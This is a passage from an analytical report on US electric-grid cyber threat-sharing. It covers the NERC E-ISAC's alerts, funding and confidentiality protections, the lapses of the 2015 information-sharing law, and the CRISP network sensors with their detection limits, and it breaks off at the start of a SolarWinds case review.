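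Two recent alerts illustrate the procedure, though neither concerned hacking. Data centers and similar customers had been disconnecting from the grid without warning, and utilities' planning studies had not predicted the sudden drops in demand. NERC issued a Level 2 alert in September 2025. The replies showed that demand from these customers might grow very quickly over the next four years and that the risks needed immediate action. The minutes in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) record that the board approved a Level 3 alert on April 16, 2026, for release around May 4. It went to six kinds of organization, including transmission owners and reliability coordinators, with multiple-choice and open questions about how they were carrying out the alert's actions.

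About eight months passed between the two alerts. NERC can move faster than that, but a warning about a rented server needs to arrive within hours, so a bulletin suits it better. With an alert, though, NERC finds out what the recipients did, and the first set of answers led it to decide that stronger action was necessary. After a bulletin, the E-ISAC may never learn whether a particular utility searched its logs, found the intruder, or ignored the bulletin.

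Requiring an answer to every bulletin would fix this, but utilities would then be reporting their weaknesses to the organization that enforces the rules, and they would probably take longer to answer and share less. The E-ISAC could instead ask a sample of members to say, voluntarily and in confidence, what they did about a few important bulletins.

### Members, money and metrics

The E-ISAC's roughly 1,800 members and partners pay nothing extra for most of its services, because NERC's charges on the industry already cover them. NERC's trustees approve the budget each August and send it to FERC, which accepted the 2026 budget, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Accepts 2026 ERO Budgets, Approves Waiver*. In their comments on the 2027 plan, the public power groups APPA, LPPC and TAPS (2026) put the planned increase in these charges at 10.3 percent a year from 2027 to 2029. At that rate, the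 $153 million planned for 2029 implies about $114 million in 2026 and $126 million in 2027. These sums are a poor guide to the cost of threat-sharing, because they pay for everything NERC does, including writing standards and overseeing audits, and part of the increase will refill its reserves.

The E-ISAC has its own chief executive, Michael Ball, and separate vice presidents for security operations and member relations. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at the watch desk at all times takes at least four full-time employees, and more to cover holidays. A small utility could hardly afford that alone, which is a good argument for sharing the cost.

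The public power groups raised their concern about duplicating federal work in July 2026. In September, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ended six free assessments for operators of critical infrastructure. The head of an industry coalition blamed "severe budget cuts" (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). The groups may still be right about duplication, because assessments are not threat intelligence. But a utility that relied on federal help now has more use for a service such as VISOR, and NERC would take a risk if it cut its own work and expected an agency with a shrinking budget to do it instead.

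The retail and hospitality industry's ISAC publishes an unusually direct measure of how many members contribute. RH-ISAC's *year in review 2025* (2026) reports that 96 percent of its members were "engaged" in 2025 and 59 percent shared intelligence, for a total of nearly 20,000 items. If the 59 percent refers to the center's 333 core members, about 196 companies shared an average of 100 items each, or two a week, and the other 137 shared nothing. Some of the 137 may have had nothing to report, and electric utilities may behave differently from shops and hotels. Still, these figures suggest that a membership total can greatly overstate how many companies supply information.

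Membership figures and counts of posts, bulletins and indicators measure activity, and satisfaction surveys measure whether members like the service. A security manager at Snohomish PUD, a public utility in Washington state, called the E-ISAC's information "relevant, timely, and actionable", which is encouraging, but the quote doesn't show what he did with it. The only outcome in the E-ISAC's guide is the unnamed partner's drop in incidents.

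The E-ISAC could easily collect better measures. It could publish the typical time between a member's first report and the bulletin that followed. It could also count the members that found an intruder because of a bulletin, which would be direct evidence of detection. VISOR is perhaps the easiest to test, because the E-ISAC can search the same public data a month later and count the exposed systems that remain. It could then compare those systems with similar ones that fell just below its threshold for sending a report, to find out whether the reports made the difference.

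### Where the chain breaks

A warning can fail at any step. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a utility has a 50 percent chance of noticing an intrusion in time to warn anyone, and a 60 percent chance of reporting what it notices. Then only 30 percent of intrusions lead to a report. If half of the warnings reach the next target before the attacker does, and half of the recipients act on them, only 7.5 percent of intrusions produce a warning that protects the next target.

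The next target is much more likely to be protected if the attacker has already hit ten utilities, because one report is enough. If each utility notices or misses the intruder independently, the chance that at least one of the ten sends a report is 97 percent, and the next target's chance of protection rises to about 24 percent. Perfect reporting would raise it only to 25 percent, so any further gain would have to come from faster bulletins and from recipients who act on them. Sharing therefore works best against attackers who use the same servers and methods on many utilities. It helps less against a state that prepares a separate server for each target or uses methods that all ten victims are likely to miss.

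Small utilities are the most likely to receive a warning and not act on it. The person who plans a utility's GridEx exercise may also be responsible for reading the bulletins, on top of several other jobs, and a feed such as ESSIX can add to that workload by producing more alarms than anyone could investigate. For such a utility, one short message about a product it owns is probably more useful than a list of a thousand suspicious addresses.

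Old and repeated indicators add to utilities' workload. A month after the attack, a harmless business may be using the rented server, and utilities that still block its address gain nothing. Utilities may also receive the same address from the E-ISAC, a federal agency and a security company. All three may have got it from the same victim, so their reports may not be independent confirmations. Sharing more indicators doesn't help if recipients can't tell which ones are new and still in use.

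Most of the delay in sharing a threat can occur before anyone knows about the problem. The one-hour deadline in CIP-008 starts when a utility determines that it has a reportable incident. The Massachusetts utility where Volt Typhoon stayed for 300 days could have reported the group within minutes of discovering it, and other utilities would still have gone most of a year without the warning. Once a utility finds something, its managers may want to understand it fully before telling outsiders, so the E-ISAC asks for incomplete reports.

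Some victims never report. They may be embarrassed or too busy, or think the incident too small to interest anyone. They may also worry that the information will reach a regulator, a court or the press. The 2015 information-sharing law removes some of the legal risk. It was due to expire in December 2026, and electric utilities had joined other industries in asking Congress to renew it (Geller, 2026, *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

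## Keeping shared information away from auditors and courts

To report a break-in frankly, a utility often has to admit a mistake. Suppose the utility in the VPN example finds that its VPN software was eight months out of date and that this helped the intruder. Other utilities with the same VPN need to know that. But if the VPN also gives access to grid control systems, the late update may violate a CIP standard, and the E-ISAC belongs to the organization that can penalize the utility for it. The utility's lawyers may therefore advise it to send only the address of the rented server, or to send nothing until they finish their own investigation.

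### The E-ISAC's code of conduct

The E-ISAC tries to remove this fear with its code of conduct, which separates it from the enforcement staff of both NERC and the regional entities. It also tells members that it does no compliance reviews. An analyst who learns about the outdated software should therefore warn other utilities without telling the auditors.

The code protects the report, but the utility must still file mandatory incident reports, and an auditor can still find the outdated software by asking for the utility's update records.

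Information can also pass from the E-ISAC to the people who write standards. In January 2020, FERC gave NERC 90 days to clarify several matters, including some about the E-ISAC, according to NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2020). NERC replied that the E-ISAC does not breach companies' confidentiality when it shares information for developing standards, RTO Insider reported in *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing*. A utility that reports a weakness may therefore help bring about a new rule for the whole industry. That seems fair, since the people writing the rules need to know how attackers get in, but a utility that expects the rule to be expensive has some reason not to report the weakness.

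Utilities gained more influence over the E-ISAC in 2015, when the ESCC, the council led by their chief executives, formed a Member Executive Committee for it (ESCC, 2017). By August 2016, the E-ISAC had twenty employees and two contractors in its Washington office. NERC (2016) told its board that the E-ISAC had worked with the committee on a guide explaining the "separation protocol" and what members should share. The E-ISAC was also recruiting a manager for member services, as the ESCC had recommended.

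It is unclear whether utilities then shared more, because neither NERC nor the ESCC seems to have published counts from before and after. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because Congress passed the information-sharing law and hackers blacked out part of Ukraine in December 2015. Either event could have made American utilities more willing to share.

Some critics think the separation is inadequate. CSC 2.0, a project that continues the work of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, concluded that NERC's role can deter utilities from sharing information. Energy Central's *NERC’s role in public-private security collaboration can deter utilities from sharing information*, an opinion post, agrees and proposes moving utilities to the ISAC that serves state and local governments. A consultant replied that the concerns were "overblown". Another consultant, Patrick Miller, writes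 in Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) that some companies disclose only what they must, partly because they worry about where the information will end up. Miller works with utilities, so this opinion deserves some weight, but a confidential survey of utilities would be better evidence.

Moving the center out of NERC would remove the conflict of interest, but the center would probably lose its share of the fees NERC charges the industry. It might then have to charge for membership, and the small utilities that most need help would be the most likely to leave.

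### FERC's request for NERC's data

Even if NERC keeps its enforcement staff away from the E-ISAC's reports, utilities may worry that FERC will ask to see them. This worry became more concrete in a dispute that began in September 2015, when FERC proposed to give itself continuous access to three NERC databases on transmission outages, power plant outages, and errors by protection systems (the devices that disconnect faulty equipment). Reporting most of this data was mandatory, and none of the databases belonged to the E-ISAC.

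FERC had a good case for its proposal. Congress had given it the power to order new standards, and it wanted to find gaps in the existing ones sooner than NERC's published summaries allowed. The databases recorded 10,787 transmission outages from 2012 to 2014 and about 2,000 protection errors in 2014 alone. Such errors have made most cascading blackouts worse, including the 2003 blackout. Resilient Societies, an outside group, went further and accused NERC of not doing or not publishing analysis that might lead to more regulation of its members. LaFleur (2015), in *Commissioner Cheryl A. LaFleur Statement*, supported the proposal but expected controversy, and said that reliability depended partly on "mutual trust" between FERC and NERC.

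FERC received 13 sets of comments, and only four supported or did not oppose the proposal. The industry's trade associations argued that the raw data would mean little without engineers to interpret it, and that FERC's access could "chill" sharing with NERC in general. They expected a "more profound" effect if FERC later asked for databases that rely on voluntary sharing, such as the E-ISAC's. NERC feared that companies would go back to sharing only what it ordered them to share, and that FERC might release details that attackers could use to choose targets. It offered FERC anonymized data instead, in two phases and with a joint working group to manage the process, according to Balch & Bingham's *NERC Submits Comments on NOPR Regarding FERC Access to NERC Databases* (2015).

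FERC gave itself direct access to NERC's databases anyway, but its final rule, *Availability of Certain North American Electric Reliability Corporation Databases to the Commission* (2016), covers only data that companies must give NERC about US facilities. FERC argued that companies would have no reason to stop volunteering information if it could see only what they were required to submit.

This was a sensible compromise, though it gives utilities less certainty than they wanted. The public power associations had asked FERC to promise not to use the data for compliance or enforcement. FERC said it wanted the data for assessing standards and understanding NERC's reports, but that it was "not precluded from using the accessed data for other statutory purposes." The rule also doesn't stop FERC from proposing access to voluntary data later. FERC dismissed concerns about this as unpersuasive,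 but a cautious lawyer might still share them.

### What the 2015 law protects

The code of conduct can't stop a customer from suing a utility or a journalist from requesting a report that the utility sent to a federal agency. In May 2025, the securities industry told Congress that before 2015 the law did not clearly shield companies from regulators, lawsuits or antitrust enforcement when they shared threat information, according to a summary in Mondo Visione, a financial news service. The antitrust risk was probably smaller than some companies feared, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had said in 2014 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Their statement couldn't prevent a private lawsuit, however.

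The 2015 information-sharing law protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as details of a scan for weak points, a software flaw, a method of exploiting it, or the harm an attack caused. In the VPN example, the server's address, the attacker's method and the flaw in the old software would all probably qualify. An email explaining why a manager postponed the update probably would not, because nobody needs it to recognize the threat. A defensive measure detects or blocks an attack, as a filter for the server's address would.

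Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that companies get the protections only if they share information as the law requires. For example, a company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

| What the company fears | What the law provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit for sharing | Courts must dismiss it | Customers can still sue over the break-in itself |
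| Public disclosure | Freedom-of-information laws don't apply, and the company keeps its legal privilege | This covers what the company gives the government |
| Use by a regulator | Governments can't use the indicators to regulate or penalize the company's lawful activities | They can use them to shape cybersecurity rules |
| An antitrust claim | Companies may exchange indicators and help one another against threats | They must do so for cybersecurity, and price-fixing remains illegal |

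The limit on regulators applies to federal, state, tribal and local governments. NERC is a private corporation, so the limit does not obviously bind it. A utility that reports to the E-ISAC therefore still depends on the code of conduct. The phrase "lawful activities" also leaves some doubt about how well the limit would protect a company that admitted to breaking a rule.

### Lapses and extensions in 2025 and 2026

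Congress gave the law a life of ten years and has since renewed it only for months at a time.

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The law expired | None |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress revived it in the bill that ended a government shutdown | January 30, 2026 |
| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signed another extension | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill extended it | December 11, 2026 |
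| December 8, 2026 | The House introduced a funding bill with a further extension | Not yet law |

The law's first lapse lasted about six weeks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) warned companies afterwards to prepare for another, which came at the end of January and lasted a few days.

Lawyers have described the February extension differently. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley, it reached back to September 30, 2025, which would protect companies that had shared information during the gaps. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* notes that Congress only changed the expiry date. One of the longer renewal bills had included a clause explicitly covering the gap, so the extension may be less clear than that bill about a company that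 shared in October 2025.

The obstacle to a long renewal of the law has mainly been one senator, not broad opposition. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 to renew it through 2035, but Rand Paul, who chairs the equivalent Senate committee, refused to allow a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the law with the federal cybersecurity agency, which has the same initials. Paul is angry about the agency's past efforts to influence what social media companies removed.

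In November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to use the annual defense bill to renew the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The December House bill would fund the government through March 19 and extend the law only briefly (Matishak 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). But Democrats take over the Senate in January, and Maggie Hassan, who is expected to succeed Paul as chair, co-sponsored a ten-year renewal. A long extension therefore looks more likely in 2027 than at any time since the law expired.

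### Whether companies shared less

The law's lapse in autumn 2025 inadvertently tested how much companies need it. NERC's *Statement on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025), issued on the first day of the lapse, described the E-ISAC's sharing as "business as usual" because the center is a private entity, but acknowledged that the law had protected utilities when they shared with the government. Utilities that shared only through the E-ISAC also lost protection, since the law covers exchanges between private companies too. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025) said that the law's renewal in November resolved ambiguities about companies' participation in ISACs.

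Officials and experts feared that the government was receiving less information, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but they gave no figures. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call a year later that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged some organizations from starting to share or sharing more.

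Daniel's account is probably the best evidence available. He wants Congress to renew the law, so he had good reason to mention a sharp drop in sharing if he had seen one. But his members had joined a group whose purpose is sharing, and a small utility with a cautious lawyer might behave differently. The shutdown also overlapped with the first lapse, so federal agencies had fewer people to receive reports whether or not the law was in force. Daniel says that the government's cybersecurity agency has since sent fewer alerts, which he blames on its lower "staffing and dollars". The E-ISAC could help show whether sharing fell by publishing how many voluntary reports it received each month in 2024 and 2025.

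Daniel recommends a medium-term renewal of the current law, which would give Congress time to update it for AI. He thinks its definitions may already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add terms for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of another company's model.

### Confidential meetings with the government

Utilities and officials also need to discuss matters that a list of threat indicators wouldn't cover, such as which military bases should get power back first, or what to do if the phones industry leaders depend on stop working. The 2015 law gives these conversations little protection. Federal law normally requires committees of outsiders who advise the government to meet in public and keep records that anyone can read, which would help an attacker.

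For almost two decades, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) exempted such meetings from the open-meeting rules, so councils such as the ESCC could speak candidly with officials. The Trump administration eliminated it in 2025, which dismayed many experts and infrastructure operators. The IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing center, asked for an urgent replacement so that companies could plan strategy and discuss risks with the government in a "legally safe environment".

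More than a year passed before the Department of Homeland Security proposed a new framework in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). Executives and officials could still talk in the meantime, but they had to consider whether a meeting might count as an advisory committee, and lawyers tend to handle that question by keeping the conversation vague.

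### What regulators give up

These protections can let a known weakness go unfixed. Suppose the utility with the outdated VPN tells the E-ISAC about it, receives good advice and does nothing. The analysts know that the utility's customers are at risk but can't tell an auditor. If the VPN serves only the office network, CIP auditors probably won't look at it anyway, so the weakness may remain until another intruder finds it.

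How much regulators lose depends on what companies would have done without the protection. If a utility would otherwise have kept quiet, regulators lose nothing by promising not to use its report, and other utilities gain a warning. Regulators do lose when a company would have reported anyway, or would have fixed the problem sooner for fear of a penalty.

Suppose 100 utilities have the same flaw, and 10 would report it without protection, but 40 would if their reports were protected. Protection then gives the industry 30 more reports, but regulators lose the chance to act on the original 10. That is worthwhile if the extra reports lead other utilities to update their software, but not if the original 10 include a large utility that goes on ignoring the flaw for years. Nobody has published the real numbers, so the case for protection rests mostly on plausible assumptions about how lawyers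 and managers behave.

The E-ISAC could reduce this drawback without involving auditors. When VISOR shows that a member has left a serious weakness exposed for several months, the E-ISAC could write to the utility's chief executive or board, who may never have heard about it from their own staff.

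## How CRISP monitors energy company networks

In 2019, only 10 percent of the E-ISAC's members shared anything through its portal, and a couple of organizations supplied much of that, according to one of the center's own plans cited in *Grid’s ‘town crier’ separates cyber signal from noise* (Vasquez, 2021). Manny Cancel, the center's chief executive at the time, said that staff have little time to write reports during an attack and that some utilities still feared NERC's auditors. CRISP addresses the lack of time with a sensor on the company's network that sends data continuously, so staff don't have to notice an intruder, decide to report it and find time to write the report.

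### From the network border to an alert

A company that joins CRISP installs an information sharing device just outside the firewall of its office network. The device passively records information about traffic between the company and the internet, without blocking or changing it. Because it sits outside the firewall, it can also record connection attempts that the firewall turns away, which may reveal that someone is scanning the whole industry for weak points.

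In the VPN example, a sensor in that position could record the address of the rented server, the address of the utility's VPN, the time of the login, and how much data went each way. It couldn't record the engineer's password, because the VPN encrypts it. It could also record DNS lookups, by which a computer finds the numerical address for a name such as a website's. Malware often looks up the name of the server that controls it, so a lookup for a strange name may be the first sign of an infected machine.

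The device encrypts its data and sends it to an analysis center at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a Department of Energy laboratory in Washington state. As of 2016, Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago also received data, according to *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities* (Behr, 2016).

The laboratories use both classified and unclassified tools to look for signs of known attackers and for patterns across the industry, according to the Department of Energy (2017). A utility can buy unclassified threat intelligence from many security companies, so the classified part is the best reason to join. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a foreign spy service rents a particular server. If the agency published the server's address, the spies would learn that they were being watched and switch to another server. PNNL can instead search the participants'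 records for the address and tell only the companies that connected to it. Even a private warning reveals part of the secret, so officials still have to decide how much to tell those companies.

A company whose traffic looks suspicious gets an alert and, when necessary, a private briefing about its own site. All participants get automated alerts about hostile internet addresses and domain names, which they can load directly into the tools that detect or block intrusions. Soon after the 2015 information-sharing law passed, Reddi reported in *Sharing can help utilities fight cyber threats* that these alerts arrived every five to 15 minutes, depending on how much was going on.

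The E-ISAC also posts some of CRISP's findings on its portal, without naming the companies that supplied the data. Utilities outside the program therefore get many of the same warnings without paying for a sensor. This helps small utilities, but it also gives any company some reason to let others pay. Companies outside the program don't, however, get an analyst searching their own traffic.

Many computers behind a firewall often share one public address, so the sensor may show only that some machine at the utility contacted a hostile server. After such an alert, the utility has to search its firewall logs to find out which one.

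Storing the data in one place also lets analysts search old records for newly identified threats. If they learn in June that a server is hostile, they can search for it in the records from March. How far back they can search depends on how long the laboratory keeps the records.

### Who owns the data

Participants keep ownership of their data, according to the E-ISAC, and the laboratories hide a company's identity when they warn others about what its sensor detected. The data are still useful to the government. After hackers inserted malicious code into an update of SolarWinds' Orion software in 2020, officials used CRISP to judge how far the electricity industry was affected.

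CRISP is one of the few government-linked programs that actively scan private American networks. Patrick Miller, the consultant who wants NERC to give up the E-ISAC, told Vasquez that utilities haven't always trusted where their information would go or who would see it. The worry is reasonable, because even without the contents of any message, a list of a company's outside connections can reveal its suppliers, its lawyers and which competitor it is talking to about a merger. A careful company would want its contract to specify who may search its data, how long the laboratory keeps them, and whether it deletes them if the company leaves, since owning the data doesn't settle these questions.

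### How much of the industry takes part

The Department of Energy launched a forerunner of CRISP around 2006. The E-ISAC took over management in 2014, and the program became fully operational in 2015.

By 2016, CRISP's participants served about three-quarters of the American population. According to the Department of Energy's March 2018 plan, as summarized in Power Magazine's *DOE Lays Out How Power Sector Could Win the Cybersecurity Battle*, 26 utilities serving 75 percent of electricity customers were taking part. The department hoped to have 100 utilities by fiscal 2021 and to halve the cost of taking part. It also expected the private sector to own and run the program eventually.

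In December 2020, the department still put coverage at roughly 75 percent. The number of participating utilities could have grown a lot by then without changing that figure, because the largest companies had joined first and each small one adds few customers. Ball (2025), the E-ISAC's chief executive, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Michael Ball* that participants served more than 90 percent of US customers by December 2025. He didn't say how many companies participated, so his testimony doesn't settle whether the program ever reached 100.

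Covering 90 percent of customers can still leave many utilities unmonitored. Twenty-six utilities served 75 percent of customers, while more than a thousand smaller ones served the rest. An attacker seeking a foothold in the industry can target any of them, and the Massachusetts utility that Volt Typhoon breached was small. The percentage also doesn't show whether generators with no retail customers have sensors, though an attack on one could harm the grid more than an attack on a utility with 50,000 households.

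### Fees, subsidies and a return on investment

In 2016, CRISP had a budget of $8 million, and participants paid most of it. People in the industry told Behr that a utility might spend several hundred thousand dollars to install the system and almost as much each year to maintain it. The budget works out to about $308,000 for each of 26 utilities, which fits their account. Mark Weatherford, a former Homeland Security official, thought small utilities would probably stay out until CRISP became "either affordable or subsidized".

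The Department of Energy considered a cheaper version, known informally as CRISP Light. In 2018 it began a subsidy, CRISP +30, for smaller utilities, mostly cooperatives and municipal companies. Some of them serve military sites in remote areas, so their traffic may interest a foreign government more than their size suggests. Ball put the past funding at about $3 million a year. If the name means the department paid for 30 extra utilities, that is about $100,000 a year for each. The department also began a pilot in 2018 that put CRISP sensors at oil and gas companies.

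Cancel said in 2021 that the price of the sensors had fallen and that CRISP was cheap compared with other security technology, though that depends on the comparison. In 2016, a Department of Homeland Security program gave classified threat data to approved technology firms, which used it to filter their customers' traffic. The program typically cost a utility about $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, and it blocked attacks, which CRISP's sensors can't do. But fewer than 10% of energy companies had joined, so price was probably not the only obstacle.

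FERC has tried to make joining CRISP more attractive to investor-owned utilities. Normally, a utility recovers a fee like this from its customers without earning a return on it. Under FERC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incentives, which Congress ordered in the 2021 infrastructure law, a utility can spread the fee over up to five years and earn a return on the part it hasn't yet recovered, somewhat as it would with the cost of a new transmission line. FERC put CRISP on a short list of spending that it presumes to qualify, along with monitoring inside a company's own network. The incentive covers only voluntary spending, so a utility can't use it for anything a CIP standard already requires.

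The incentive is small. A utility that spreads a $300,000 fee evenly over five years and earns 8 percent on the balance at the start of each year would earn $24,000 in the first year and $72,000 over all five. Much of that only compensates the utility for waiting for its money. Each utility has to apply to FERC for the incentive, and a company with billions of dollars in revenue may not think $72,000 justifies the legal work. FERC had also proposed raising the return on equity for such spending by two percentage points, but left this out of the final rule.

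The rule also does little to attract municipal utilities and cooperatives, the utilities that CRISP most lacks. FERC doesn't set rates for most of them, and they have no shareholders to reward. A subsidy such as CRISP +30 is much more likely to persuade them to join.

### What pooling the data adds

Suppose an attacker uses the same server against 30 participants, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of noticing it. The chance that all 30 miss it is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent, so the chance that at least one notices is about 79 percent. In general, if n companies each independently notice with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

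One company's discovery helps the other 29 because the laboratory can search their records for the same address. A utility with a 5 percent chance of finding the intruder alone has a 79 percent chance that at least one of the 30 companies will find it.

This advantage disappears if the attacker uses a new server for every victim. There is still a 79 percent chance that at least one company notices something, but the address it reports won't appear in any other company's records. Each utility then has only its own 5 percent chance of finding its intruder, so on average between one and two of the 30 do.

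Many attackers fall somewhere in between, and reuse each server for a few victims.

| Victims attacked from each server | Chance that at least one of them notices it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |

A careful attacker can easily stay near the top of the table. Analysts can recover some of the advantage if the servers share another trait, such as an unusual software setting or domain names bought on the same day. The attacker then has to vary these traits too, which takes more work than renting another machine.

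The formula also assumes that the companies' chances are independent, which overstates the chance of detection. Many utilities buy the same security products and have the same gaps. Suppose that half of all attacks use a method that nobody can detect, and that each company has a 10 percent chance of noticing any other attack. Each company's average chance is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of 30 companies notices an attack falls from 79 percent to 48 percent. Adding more companies barely helps, because the chance can never exceed 50 percent.

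If the attacker works through the victims one by one, the odds of discovery don't exceed 50% until the 14th. By then, the early victims may have had an intruder for months. The stored records can still help those companies find out that someone got in and when.

The formula underestimates CRISP in one respect, because it assumes that one company has to recognize the attack by itself. A single connection to an unfamiliar server looks unremarkable at one utility, but an analyst who finds the same connection at eight utilities in a week has a reason to investigate. Pooling data can therefore catch an attack that no participant would have noticed alone, though this again depends on the attacker reusing something, such as a server.

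### What the border sensors miss

A sensor at the border of a company's network can't record traffic that doesn't cross that border. An intruder who controls one office computer may move from it to a file server without producing any traffic outside the company. An employee working from home may open the company's files in a commercial cloud service without going through the company's network. The sensor can also miss traffic that uses a branch office's own internet connection, or a forgotten modem that a manufacturer installed at a substation years ago.

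The use of stolen passwords is hard to detect for a different reason. If an intruder logs in to the VPN with a real engineer's password, the sensor records an ordinary VPN session. The address the intruder connects from may give them away, but Volt Typhoon avoids this by sending its traffic through hacked routers in homes and small offices, so it comes from the same kind of address as an engineer working from home. Once inside, the group mainly uses the victim's own administrative tools, which leaves less foreign software to find. These methods remove many of the clues that border sensors are good at finding, though CRISP still reported on Volt Typhoon before the public warnings of May 2023.

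An intruder may not need to steal a password if a utility hires them and issues one. According to Ball, North Korea has sent thousands of workers to apply for remote technology jobs in North America under false identities, sometimes using deepfakes. The best defenses against this are background checks, careful interviews and monitoring for unapproved remote-control software.

Encryption further limits what the sensors can show. An analyst can see that a computer sent two gigabytes to a cloud storage service, but usually not whether the data included drawings of a substation. An unusual amount of data sent at an unusual hour is a reason to call the utility, which then has to find out what was sent.

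### Sensors on control systems

CRISP's most obvious gap is operational technology (OT), which an attacker would need to reach to cause a blackout. The Department of Energy has been trying to close this gap since at least 2017, when it announced CYOTE (Cybersecurity for the Operational Technology Environment), a pilot with four utilities. In 2018, the department planned for an OT sensor by 2019 and wide use across the industry by 2020.

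That was far too optimistic. NERC's *E-ISAC Expands Key Cybersecurity Program* (November 2020) was still announcing two new pilots. CYOTE later became a more modest method from Idaho National Laboratory that helps utilities work out whether odd behavior in their equipment could be an attack.

The best-documented pilot combined CRISP with Essence, an OT sensor developed by NRECA, the cooperatives' association. Essence inspects the contents of messages on a control network and uses the physics of the grid to spot anomalies, according to the Department of Energy (2020). For example, if a message indicates that a breaker is open while current still flows through the line, either a device is faulty or someone is sending false data.

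Nine utilities took part, and the Department of Energy's *Essence™ Integration Pilot (EIP)* (2023) reports the results. The team built a second device to send Essence's data to the laboratory, where analysts looked for OT traffic that also appeared in CRISP's border sensor data. A match meant that something on the control network was communicating with the outside world, and the analysts tried to determine whether it should have been.

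Some cases are fairly easy to judge. An engineer who connects from the office network to change a setting is probably doing their job. A command from outside the company to operate equipment is probably an attack, although a few utilities legitimately send such commands over the internet. Data leaving the control network are harder to judge, because the utility may be sending them to its accountants or an intruder may be stealing them.

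Much of the work was routine, such as keeping the clocks on the two kinds of device in agreement so that analysts could tell whether two records described the same network exchange. At very large sites, the volume of data overwhelmed the equipment. Where the Essence sensor had no direct cable to the sharing device, its data flooded the control network that the sensor was supposed to protect. The department now wants sensors to discard unimportant data on site and send much less to the laboratory.

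The CIP standards slowed the pilot too. A utility must document and justify every connection that crosses the electronic boundary around its important control systems, including a connection to a security sensor. It also has to know what software is running inside that boundary, so NRECA and PNNL couldn't update their devices without the utility's oversight. Adjusting the systems to meet these requirements took longer than the team had planned.

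The rules help security, because a sensor with an outside connection and software that updates itself could give an attacker a way in. The SolarWinds hackers got into their victims' networks through an update to network monitoring software, and about a quarter of the utilities that answered NERC's questions had installed it. Utilities were right to check the new devices, and the team should have planned for those checks.

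The Department of Energy called the pilot a success because the team showed it could add data from an experimental outside sensor to CRISP's system. CRISP also gained five participants from a part of the industry that had seldom joined. The team had little data for testing whether the combination catches intruders, because most data from working utilities should contain no attacks, and even routine events such as an operator opening a breaker are rare. The department wants to build a laboratory network where it can stage attacks and blackouts, much as Liberty Eclipse does for human defenders.

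OT monitoring has since grown, partly outside CRISP. NRECA now sells a newer version of Essence, and the E-ISAC announced in 2021 that it was working with Dragos, an industrial security company, on another way to scan control networks. Later that year, the Department of Energy (2021) announced $10 million for the associations of municipal and cooperative utilities to improve the security of control systems. More monitoring helps individual utilities, but it provides pooled detection only if they share what their sensors find.

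### The Energy Threat Analysis Center

Sensor data often need an explanation that only people can give. An intelligence analyst may know that a foreign group is interested in a certain model of controller, but not that utilities use it only in small substations. An engineer would know where it is used, but may not know about the group's interest.

The Department of Energy runs the Energy Threat Analysis Center (ETAC), where government and industry experts meet regularly in both classified and unclassified settings. They have worked on threats from Russia's war in Ukraine, attacks through suppliers, and weaknesses in operational technology (OT). The center is also meant to connect the energy industry to a wider group that the federal cybersecurity agency runs for all critical industries.

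The arrangement is promising, but a list of subjects discussed is another measure of activity rather than results. Better evidence would be a case in which an engineer's comment changed the government's assessment and the resulting warning led utilities to fix something. Some of that evidence may be secret, but the department could still publish how many warnings came out of the center's meetings and how long they took to reach utilities that did not attend.

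ETAC was still a pilot in December 2025, when Ball asked Congress to authorize it. The House passed a bill to do so on June 29, 2026 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *House Passes Energy and Commerce Legislation to Strengthen Grid and Cyber Security*, 2026). The office of Congressman Gabe Evans (2026), one of the sponsors, said the bill had gone to the Senate and would extend the center's authorization through 2031. Authorization gives a program a legal basis, but Congress normally has to provide the money separately.

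## What real intrusions and outside reviews show

GridEx, the E-ISAC and CRISP are meant to help in a real break-in. Investigators have published a good deal about three: the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, the Volt Typhoon intrusion in Massachusetts, and the December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites. In each case it matters who noticed the intruders, how long that took, who warned whom, and what the warning changed.

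### SolarWinds, 2020

Spies hid malicious code in SolarWinds' Orion software. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* dates their intrusions to at least March 2020. Nobody raised the alarm until December, when the security company FireEye found the code while investigating a theft from its own network. Some affected utilities very probably had CRISP sensors, but there is no public sign that CRISP flagged the malware in those nine months.

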